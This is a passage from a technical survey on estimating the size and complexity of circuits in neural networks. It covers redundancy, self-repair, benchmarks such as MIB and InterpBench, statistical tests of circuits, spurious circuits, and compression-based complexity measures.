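| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

A search can test an edge by corrupting it in a clean run or by restoring it in a corrupted run. Corrupting one edge moves the output from the first column of numbers to the middle one. This changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate, so this test gives no reason to keep either OR edge. Restoring one edge moves the output from the last column to the middle one, which changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate.

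How much a search misses also depends on the method. EAP scores each edge while leaving all the others unchanged, so it misses both edges of an OR gate when it corrupts clean runs, and both edges of an AND gate when it restores corrupted ones. ACDC and Edge Pruning find one of the two edges in each case, and which one they find depends on the order of the tests or the starting masks. Most searches corrupt clean runs, so the edges missing from published circuits are usually OR edges.

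To find all three kinds of gate, Chen and colleagues ran the searches in both directions. They labelled an edge AND if only the corrupting search found it, OR if only the restoring search found it, and ADDER if both did. The labels are reliable only if the two searches produce circuits of about the same size. If one circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the other is too small to include, and these are mislabelled as AND or OR.

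On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges depended heavily on the search method. ACDC's circuits had nearly equal numbers of each. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning also found few AND edges, so most of its edges were ADDER edges. The proportions therefore don't measure how redundant the model is, but ACDC's figures give a rough idea of how much redundancy could affect circuit size. If a third of a circuit's edges belong to OR gates, and each gate has at least two of them, the circuit could lose at least a sixth of its edges and stay faithful.

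The gates were also consistent with the known IOI mechanism. The edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually combined inputs from heads with different functions.

Redundancy explains some of the variation between repeated searches. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, searching in both directions reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation, because two circuits of 1,000 edges differ on 500 at the 60% overlap that Bhaskar and colleagues found typical of Edge Pruning.

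### Completeness

Researchers call a circuit complete if it includes everything that matters to the behaviour. One test, used by Wang and colleagues, is whether the circuit responds like the full network when the same components are ablated in both. In the OR gate, a circuit containing only A₁ fails because ablating A₁ drops the circuit's output to 0 while the full network's stays at 1. A thorough test has to try every subset of the circuit, about 67 million for 26 heads, so researchers test a sample.

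Chen and colleagues use a test that takes less compute. They remove the whole circuit from the network and measure how much worse the network does the task. A larger drop means a more complete circuit. Their two-way circuits were more complete by this test than ordinary ones of the same size, and with ACDC and Edge Pruning they were about as faithful.

The removal test doesn't require a full account of the mechanism, however. A circuit that passes it is in effect a blocking set, and a small blocking set can leave out a lot. One example in the paper has six edges:

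B₁ = A₁ AND A₂
B₂ = A₃ OR A₄
C = B₁ + B₂

The smallest faithful circuit has five edges, because it can leave out either A₃ or A₄. According to the paper, the smallest circuit that passes the removal test also has five, because removing one edge of the AND gate is enough to disable it. That is correct for the case the paper analyses, a single gate connected directly to the output. But in this example, cutting only the two edges into C already turns off the output, so a "complete" circuit could have only two edges. Searching for the smallest circuit that is faithful, or the smallest that passes the removal test, would therefore not find all six edges.

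### Self-repair

Both inputs to an OR gate are always active, but networks also have components that do little until another component is ablated. Later components then change their output in a way that makes up for the loss, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. The best-known example is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the effect is. On the paper's prompts, GPT-2 Small has an average logit difference of 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowers it only to 2.29, while the eight backups roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

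Self-repair makes lower bounds harder to get. The model keeps 89% of its logit difference without the three name movers, so they aren't a blocking set at a threshold of 85%, even though they do most of the copying in the intact model. A blocking set would have to include some of the backups too, and larger blocking sets are harder to find and give weaker bounds.

Redundancy also hides components from ordinary searches. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component as long as the rest of the network is intact. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated, so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart.

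#### Conditional co-ablation

Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set S of components that researchers already know about, such as the name movers. For every other component u, it calculates

score(u) = (effect of ablating u after ablating S) − (effect of ablating u with S intact).

The effect is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. In the OR gate, let S be A₁. Ablating A₂ doesn't change the output while A₁ is intact, but changes it by 1 once A₁ is ablated, so A₂ scores 1. An irrelevant component scores 0 because it has no effect in either case. A component that has the same effect whether or not S is ablated also scores 0, which is useful because an ordinary search would already have found it.

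Ablating all of S at once matters because testing components in pairs can miss redundancy. If three components can each do the job alone, ablating any two has no effect, since the third still does the job. The third can be found by putting the other two in S and ablating it along with them. The method needs only two runs for each candidate plus two that all candidates share, which comes to 284 runs over the prompts for the 141 heads in GPT-2 Small other than the name movers.

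The method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. As a check, Gong and colleagues repeated the test using as S each of 16 other sets of three heads whose ablation disturbed the model about as much. The figure fell to 40%, so the method responds specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

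Even at 94%, about eight other heads rank above each backup on average, so the top eight can't all be backups that Wang and colleagues listed. Some of the extra heads may be undocumented backups. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs to stop them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead.

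They also tested completeness by comparing how much a circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are ablated. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 for the circuit without backups plus the top eight heads. A cruder ranking, which took the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were ablated, gave a difference of 0.18. But ablating those heads disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text much more, so a circuit that includes the wrong heads can still score well on this measure.

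Evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues looked for backups to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in eight models from six other families. In every model, adding the heads they found made the circuit more complete than adding random heads did. In a harder comparison, their heads improved completeness more than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. The method also needs a starting set S, so it can extend a known circuit but can't find one from scratch.

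### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, a computer can test all the subgraphs and count the ones that work. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* does this for a perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute exclusive or. A subgraph counts as a perfect circuit if it gives the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. This network has 85 perfect circuits.

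The count overstates the number of real alternatives if some of these circuits are just smaller circuits with harmless parts added. In the toy network of six nodes, 16 subgraphs are faithful but only five are subset-minimal. However, the paper reports that choosing the simplest or sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. It also questions whether we should reject a quite different circuit for having one more node.

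Even one circuit can have many interpretations. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 each, counting every way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. A circuit's size therefore doesn't determine how complicated its algorithm is.

The researchers repeated the experiment on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. No network had just one interpretation, and the median number of interpretations, over all the circuits found in a network, rose from 38 to 910,000. These counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

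Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. This might mean that large models, which do many things with the same weights, have less room for redundancy than these experiments suggest. But the researchers still found redundancy in a larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and three hidden layers of 3 neurons. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 working circuits. Each of these becomes a working circuit for the whole network if we keep all the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 too.

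### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and check whether the results differ in any way that matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 copying circuits with ACDC that allow this comparison. For each of the five Pythia models, they ran the search three times on each of four groups of tokens, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture of all four, sampling new tokens each time.

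The circuits shared few edges, especially in larger models. In the largest, with 1.4 billion weights, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a given group of tokens appeared in all three runs of the search. Two circuits for the same group shared 38.5% of their combined edges, and two circuits for different groups shared 36.6%. So changing the group of tokens changed the circuit only slightly more than rerunning the search did.

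The circuits nonetheless worked about equally well. When the researchers tested a circuit on sequences from another run with the same group of tokens, it was 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own sequences. On sequences from other groups, accuracy fell by an average of only two or three percentage points.

They also tested the full models by copying the activations at the last position from a run on one kind of token into a run on another. In every model except the smallest, the output then followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both runs used the same kind of token. This suggests that the models handle rare and common tokens in the same way. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these, the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and behaviour, which shows that the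 tests can detect a real difference.

Some of the circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens got 92% of the sequences of more common tokens right, but circuits found with more common tokens got only 72% of the sequences of rarer tokens right. The smaller circuits for common tokens seem to have lost edges that help with harder sequences. Pairs of circuits also agreed on which sequences they got right only 78% to 93% of the time, so even circuits with similar overall accuracy don't compute exactly the same function.

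These circuits look like different routes through one mechanism, with some parts that every route uses and others that can replace each other. Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero, which wouldn't happen if an independent second circuit remained.

### Which size to report

There are two sensible ways to state a size when a behaviour has several circuits. One is to report the smallest. The other is to report a range, from the shared core (the components that all the circuits contain) to the union (the components that appear in at least one). For a gate with two edges, the answers look like this:

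| Gate | Smallest faithful circuit | Shared core | Union | Fewest edges to remove to silence the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ADDER | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The size of the smallest circuit is the minimum number of the network's components that are enough for the behaviour. This number is well defined even if many circuits tie for smallest, and it is the right one for testing the circuit hypothesis. But the smallest circuit leaves out backup components, so it is a poor guide for switching the behaviour off.

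The range instead measures how much of the network takes part. It runs from the size of the core, which contains only the parts that every explanation must include, to the size of the union, which also contains the alternatives. The union should be taken over subset-minimal circuits only. Otherwise it would contain every useless component, since each one can be added to some faithful circuit. In the six-node toy network, the five subset-minimal circuits have no node in common and their union has five nodes, so the range is zero to five. The smallest circuit has one node.

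The size of the core of all faithful circuits is a lower bound on the size of the smallest, since every faithful circuit contains the core. This bound doesn't depend on monotonicity. A core calculated from only a sample of circuits may not give a lower bound, because another search might find a circuit that lacks some of its components. Adding circuits to the sample can only shrink the core and enlarge the union, so the range between their sizes is hard to interpret without knowing how many searches were run.

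The circuits from the largest Pythia model have about 2,260 edges on average. Two of them with the overlap typical for one group of tokens share about 1,250 edges and contain about 3,260 distinct edges in total. Including more circuits would widen the gap between the shared count and the total.

The core may also be unable to do the task. In the Pythia models, the edges found for all five sets of tokens recovered between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. In all but the smallest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues made up nearly all of the shortfall by also keeping edges found for only three or four of the sets. This is a practical way to remove edges that a single search found by chance, but it could fail where redundancy is spread evenly. If an OR gate has five inputs and each of five searches finds a different one, no input appears in three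 or more searches, so the combined circuit leaves out all five and loses the signal.

For IOI, the 13-head circuit is a better estimate of how few heads can do the task, while the 26-head circuit is a better estimate of how many take part. Eight of the 26 are backup heads, and excluding them reduces the count to 18 for the same mechanism.

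## Testing size estimates against known circuits and random baselines

Researchers can't check whether the true size of the IOI circuit is nearer 13 heads or 26, because nobody designed GPT-2 Small's mechanism. They can instead test their search methods on networks whose circuits they already know. For ordinary networks, they can check whether a recovered circuit does better than a random one of the same size, and whether the search also returns a circuit when the network has no mechanism for the task.

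### Networks with a known circuit

In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. One such program calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP gives each token a 1 if it is an x and a 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the next layer averages these numbers. The other components do nothing, so anyone can identify the circuit from the program.

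Tracr networks are an easy test because their surplus components have no effect on the output. In a trained network, many components have small effects, and a search has to determine which of them matter.

InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of networks that are closer to ordinary ones. Gradient descent sets their weights, but the training imposes a circuit chosen in advance:

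1. Write a program with intermediate values, and assign each value to a node in the network.
2. Run the program on one input, but replace an intermediate value with the value it takes on a second input.
3. Make the same replacement in the network, using the activation of the assigned node.
4. Adjust the weights until the network gives the program's answer.
5. Also replace activations at nodes outside the circuit, and adjust the weights until this no longer changes the output.

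Even here, the size of the imposed circuit is strictly an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Training determines which nodes take part, but an edge between two of them might carry nothing useful, and the program might include a step that the test inputs never require.

#### When the count is right and the circuit is wrong

Suppose we know that a circuit has ten edges, and three searches return the following (the numbers are invented):

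| Search | Edges returned | Correct | Missed | Surplus | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The error in size is the number of surplus edges minus the number of missed ones. For search A, these numbers are equal, so its size estimate is right even though it found only six of the ten edges. Search B overestimates the size by 40% but is the only one that found the whole circuit. On a network whose circuit we didn't already know, we would see only the number of edges returned. A faithfulness test might show that A and C missed edges, but it wouldn't reveal B's surplus edges.

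Agreement between two searches is weaker evidence than agreement with a known circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the top 200 edges from two attribution methods, on models that grade other models' answers. On average, 42% of the edges that either method selected were in both lists, or about 118 of each list's 200. An overlap above 5.8% would almost never occur by chance. The paper suggests that the model has several circuits for the same behaviour. But since both methods had to return exactly 200 edges, one of them could also have missed some edges and filled its list with others.

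Researchers often score a ranking of edges against a known circuit by the probability that a random circuit edge ranks above a random non-circuit edge, the measure that Conmy and colleagues used. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On held-out networks with known circuits, the method in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* has a median score of 0.946, compared with 0.926 for an adapted existing method. Even a score this high can be a poor guide to circuit size. If a graph has 32,491 edges and 100 of them form the circuit, a score of 0.946 means that an average of about 1,750 non-circuit edges rank above each circuit edge. A cut-off low enough to include most of the circuit would then overestimate its size many times over.

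### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare search methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They use four public language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a fifth that they trained in the style of InterpBench to do IOI with a known circuit.

For each method, they build circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and measure the faithfulness of each. They then calculate two areas. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and a higher value is better. CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and a lower value is better. These are some of the results, along with the separation score on the known circuit:

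| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 Small | CMD: IOI, Qwen 2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ablating each edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
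| Trained edge mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution to nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is best on average over both measures. Ranking nodes does badly because selecting a node includes all its outgoing edges. More surprisingly, ablating each edge separately is best for IOI in GPT-2 Small but worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, and they note that the effect of removing one edge may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing many.

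The methods also rank differently on the known circuit. The overall winner scores 0.71 on it, slightly below plain EAP. This is only one model, but it suggests that high faithfulness on ordinary networks doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges.

#### What the areas reveal about size

CMD gives very little information about how small a circuit can be, because sizes of 1% or less have a combined weight of only about 1.4% in the area, while sizes of 20% or more have 85%.

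Suppose one method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 0.1% of the edges, while another stays at 0 until it includes 2%. In GPT-2 Small, the first needs about 32 edges and the second about 650. Their CMDs are 0 and 0.014, which round to 0.00 and 0.01. The top methods in the table differ by amounts like this, so we can't tell from their scores which one gives the tighter bound. Mueller and colleagues say that their measure of minimality is mainly useful for comparing methods.

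If a useless method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to half the network, and 1 only for the whole network, its CMD would be 0.75. Random rankings get almost exactly the same CMD, so a random half of the edges usually recovers very little of the behaviour.

CPR has a different problem, because circuits can outperform the full model. EAP-IG with blended inputs has a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, which means that its circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the model does. Its CMD of 0.03 on the same task must come from different circuits, because an area of 1.85 under the curve leaves at least 0.85 between the curve and 1. Both results use the same edge scores, but the CPR circuits keep the edges with the highest positive scores, which makes them good at the task. The CMD circuits behave more like the model because they keep the edges with the largest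 absolute scores, so only they give a credible upper bound on the size of a faithful circuit.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that harm performance, because small circuits do badly when these components come first in the ranking. The objection is fair if the aim is to list everything important, but a small circuit made up mostly of harmful components isn't faithful, so the penalty seems right for estimating size.

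#### Results since the first release

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. This raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43.

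Another team recalculated EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. This gave some of the lowest CMDs, including 0.01 for IOI in Qwen 2.5. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, however, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG.

In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* introduced JuntaLearner, which ablates sets of attention heads together and learns which sets matter most. On the benchmark's public test data, a single run without tuning had a better CMD than the circuits released by the developers of a rival method, MAttr. It also did better on two measures the paper adds. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is ablated, and "net" is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. For example, if ablating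 a circuit removed 90% of the model's performance on IOI and an average of 60% on other tasks, the net score would be 0.3, which would suggest that other tasks also use many of the circuit's components. These comparisons come from JuntaLearner's own developers.

The table doesn't include ACDC, so the ranking doesn't show which search returns the smallest circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on their copying task, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the accuracy of the four larger Pythia models, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's to be faithful. A method can therefore rank first on the benchmark and still greatly overestimate a circuit's size.

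### Statistical tests of a single circuit

Benchmarks compare search methods, but we may also want to test one particular circuit. Claudia Shi and colleagues developed five tests for this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Three are strict:

- For equivalence, they run the circuit and the full model on each prompt and record which scores higher. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time. A circuit fails if the evidence shows that its share of wins is more than ten percentage points from half.
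- For independence, they remove the circuit from the model. If nothing relevant to the task remains, the scores of what is left should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- For minimality, they compare the circuit's edges with edges that are probably useless. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure how much the score changes. Repeating this 10,000 times for the larger circuits shows how much a useless edge typically matters. An edge in the original circuit passes unless there is good evidence that removing it matters less than the top 10% of these changes.

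They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found by hand:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of x | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

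The Tracr results are reassuring because a test should accept circuits known to be correct. Of the other circuits, the two that did best come from very small transformers, while IOI and Greater-Than come from GPT-2 Small.

The minimality failures also give tighter upper bounds on circuit size. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without making either less faithful. Conmy and colleagues counted 262 edges in the Greater-Than circuit and 1,041 in the IOI circuit, so roughly 130 and 830 would remain. Other searches have found circuits for both tasks that are much smaller than even these trimmed versions.

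Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so, like any test of local minimality, it can miss pairs of edges whose effects cancel. The equivalence test ignores how far apart the scores are, so a circuit that scored much too high on half the prompts and much too low on the rest would pass. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests if there isn't enough data to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

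### Random circuits of the same size

The other two tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compare a circuit with random ones, built from random paths between the input and the output. The paper points out that it is hard to know whether a faithfulness score is impressive without such a comparison. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. The two circuits may be larger than necessary, but they are very unlikely to be arbitrary sets of edges.

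Comparing the damage from removal was less informative. When Shi and colleagues used corrupted activations, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more harm than removing the whole model. This doesn't happen with zero ablation. Corrupting every activation makes the model behave as it does on the corrupted prompt, while corrupting only the circuit produces a mixture of original and corrupted activations that can move the output further from the right answer.

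#### TinySQL

Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, give a good example of how much a random baseline can change the interpretation of a score. They trained small language models to turn English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. Most of their circuits come from a model with two layers of 16 heads. They used EAP to choose heads for each task, set the output of all the other heads to zero, and compared the result with random circuits of similar size:

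| Model and task | Kept | Accuracy recovered | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model trained on basic queries, tested on basic queries | 14 of 32 heads | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| Two-layer model trained on harder queries, tested on basic queries | 19 of 32 heads | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| Same, tested on sorted queries | 16 of 32 heads | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Same, tested on queries with totals and averages | 18 of 32 heads | 78.3% | 66.7% |
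| 24-layer model, tested on basic queries | 14 of 24 layers | 71.6% | 30.0% |

The second circuit has the highest accuracy, but 19 random heads recover 83%, so choosing them carefully adds just 15 percentage points. The last circuit has the lowest accuracy but by far the largest advantage over random selection. EAP did better than random selection in all five cases, so at least some of the components it selected are relevant. Still, circuits that keep about half the heads, or more than half the layers, are weak evidence that the mechanism is small.

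Mean ablation gave much smaller circuits. One kept a single head, 3% of the total, and recovered 99% of the accuracy. Harrasse and colleagues left these circuits out of their main results because random circuits of the same size did about as well. The untouched MLPs and the averages that replace the ablated heads probably produce nearly all of the accuracy, so the result doesn't show that a single head does the task. A circuit with no heads might also pass under this ablation.

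### Finding circuits that were never there

Even a circuit that easily outperforms random ones may do the task differently from the full network. It is fairer to compare the circuit with those the same search finds in a network that hasn't learned the task.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took a large image classifier with random weights and gave each weight a trainable score. They ran the network with only the top-scoring 30% of weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusted the scores but not the weights. The resulting subnetwork sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with about 73% accuracy, matching a somewhat larger network trained in the usual way.

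This works because choosing weights can replace adjusting them. Twenty random numbers have over a million subsets, each with its own total, so there is almost always a subset whose total is very close to the value needed. In the same year, Eran Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network.

Ramanujan's subnetwork had about 20 million weights, so it doesn't show that a search could produce a spurious 100-edge circuit just as easily. The minimum size of a spurious circuit has to be measured, and there is now some evidence from language models.

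#### Circuits pruned from weight-sparse models

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, then pruned them with trained masks to find a circuit for each task. A later replication on small models of this kind confirmed that the circuits tend to be smaller than those in ordinary models and look easy to interpret, but it also found several signs that they don't reflect what the model was doing.

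In one task, about 10 nodes were enough to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home" with "she" or "he". The experimenter then changed the correct answers to "when" for women's names and "is" for men's, a nonsense task that the model had no reason to learn. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of these right. The search probably used the model's real ability to tell the names apart and created only the connection to the answers. Still, a 30-node circuit from this search is poor evidence that the model itself does the task.

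Another sign came from the ordinary pronoun task. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word back to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every word. It can still copy the right information because the search kept only nodes that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Some nodes also change roles, including one that responds to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the pruned circuit.

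The clearest failure involved prompts with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right pronoun matches the first name ("him"). The search used only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 found a circuit that did well on these prompts. Many of those circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in that case, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule that those circuits use.

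Part of the reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. With most nodes gone, the residual stream is smaller, so layer normalisation scales it up more, which can make a few weak contributions look strong. Fixing the scaling at its values in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise better to the two-person prompts in a larger model, but worse in a smaller one.

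#### What such a circuit bounds

The pronoun circuit does the task in a new way, without an attention pattern that the network's own mechanism includes. Its 10 nodes are therefore an upper bound only on the size of the smallest subgraph that can do the task, as with any such circuit. With mean ablation, the replication's circuits had around 100 nodes. That may be closer to the size of the network's mechanism, but nobody has shown that it is.

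The error can also affect comparisons, because a model with an unusually small circuit might just contain a convenient shortcut that it never uses.

### Checks that would expose the error

Several checks can tell whether a search has found part of the mechanism or put together a new one:

- Shuffle the weights within each layer and run the same search. If it finds a circuit that is nearly as small and accurate, the original result says little about what the network learned.
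- Run the search on a nonsense version of the task with the same prompts. The size of the circuit it finds is a rough guide to how large a circuit the search can invent. A real circuit should be much smaller.
- Test the circuit on prompts for which different rules give different answers and, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues did for IOI, on prompts that the full model gets wrong.
- Record each component's activations in the circuit and in the full model, on the same prompts. If a head attends to different words, or a neuron responds to different names, the circuit is using it in a new way.
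- Restore random groups of the ablated components. This exposes circuits that work only because the ablated parts happen to cancel out.

A test that restores components can be too strict if an algorithm chooses the worst possible group to restore for each prompt, because the algorithm could exploit small amounts of noise to break even a correct circuit. Breaking a correct circuit is harder if the algorithm must use the same group for a whole batch of prompts. As with the lower bounds from blocking sets, a circuit will often have to be larger to pass the test.

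## Measures of complexity that do not cut out a subgraph

Some measures of complexity don't select components, so they avoid the choices of graph, ablation and threshold that affect a circuit's size. They are based on how far the weights can be compressed, how much the weights can vary, or how long an explanation of the network's behaviour has to be. Most describe the whole network rather than one mechanism in it. Training makes a network more complex according to some of these measures but not others.

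### Compression

File compression gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity because the compressed file and the software that unpacks it together make a program that prints the original data. The bound is very loose for a network's raw weights because most of their digits are noise from random initialisation and training, and noise doesn't compress.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, remove the noise first, much as JPEG discards detail that people can't see. Their method looks for simpler weights that leave the network's loss on its training data nearly unchanged:

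1. Replace each layer's weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, a product of thinner matrices that keeps its strongest patterns. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 numbers, but an approximation of rank 10 needs only about 6,400.
2. Round every number to the nearest multiple of some step size.
3. If the loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε, compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and record the size.
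4. Try other ranks and step sizes, and keep the smallest file.

The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with simpler approaches. The size of the smallest file is an upper bound on the description length of the simplest network whose loss is within ε of the original's. The bound doesn't apply to the original weights, which still contain the noise.

DeMoss and colleagues used the method to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by 113. They gave each network 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible equations for one operation. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised these, then fell as they began to solve new ones. Networks trained without regularisation (pressure towards simple weights) never learned to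 solve new equations, and their compressed size stayed high.

This is what we would expect if the networks replaced a lookup table with a rule. A table of 2,550 answers, at 6.8 bits each, takes about 17,000 bits, while a program for modular addition is very short. But a smaller file doesn't prove that the true complexity fell, since the later weights may just be easier for this compressor to shrink. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without the low-rank step, the files were about twice as large. The rise and fall also disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. The main experiments used a loose tolerance, ε = 1, which could let compression turn a network that was certain of every right answer into one that gave each of them a probability of only 37%. However, the pattern also appeared at other tolerances.

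The method describes a whole network, which is reasonable here because each network does only one task. To bound the complexity of a single mechanism in a language model, researchers could measure the loss only on the mechanism's task and ignore any damage the compression does to performance on other tasks.

### The Block Decomposition Method

File compressors mainly find repetition. A short program can generate the digits of π, for example, but bzip2 compresses them no better than random digits. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) is designed to detect this kind of structure in small blocks of bits.

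It relies on a table of scores that researchers made by running huge numbers of very small programs, in the form of Turing machines with only a few states. The score of a block is −log₂ of the share of halting machines that print it, so a block that many tiny programs print counts as simple. The table covers all 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks of zeros and ones. To score a larger grid, we cut it into blocks and calculate

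BDM = the sum, over distinct blocks, of (the block's score + log₂ of the number of times it occurs).

Suppose a grid contains one block 64 times and another 32 times, with scores of 22 and 26 bits. Its BDM is (22 + 6) + (26 + 5) = 59 bits.

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, applied BDM to small networks whose weights can take only two values. They trained 200 copies of each design and found that BDM fell along with the training loss. For a medium-sized network learning handwritten digits, BDM's correlation with training loss was 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs. On data from smartphone motion sensors, BDM had no clear advantage over entropy.

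Sakabe and colleagues take the results as support for the idea that learning is a form of compression, but a control experiment makes that less convincing. In a preprint of the same paper, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random inputs with random labels, which a network can only memorise. BDM still had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.77 with the loss, probably because random initial weights already score close to the maximum, so almost any training lowers the score, whatever the network learns.

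BDM estimates Kolmogorov complexity but is not an upper bound on it, because it leaves out where each block goes. The problem is severe for large grids. A random grid of a billion bits would contain every possible block about 950 times. If the average score of a block were 30 bits, the grid's BDM would be about 2.6 million bits, although nearly all such grids have a Kolmogorov complexity close to a billion bits.

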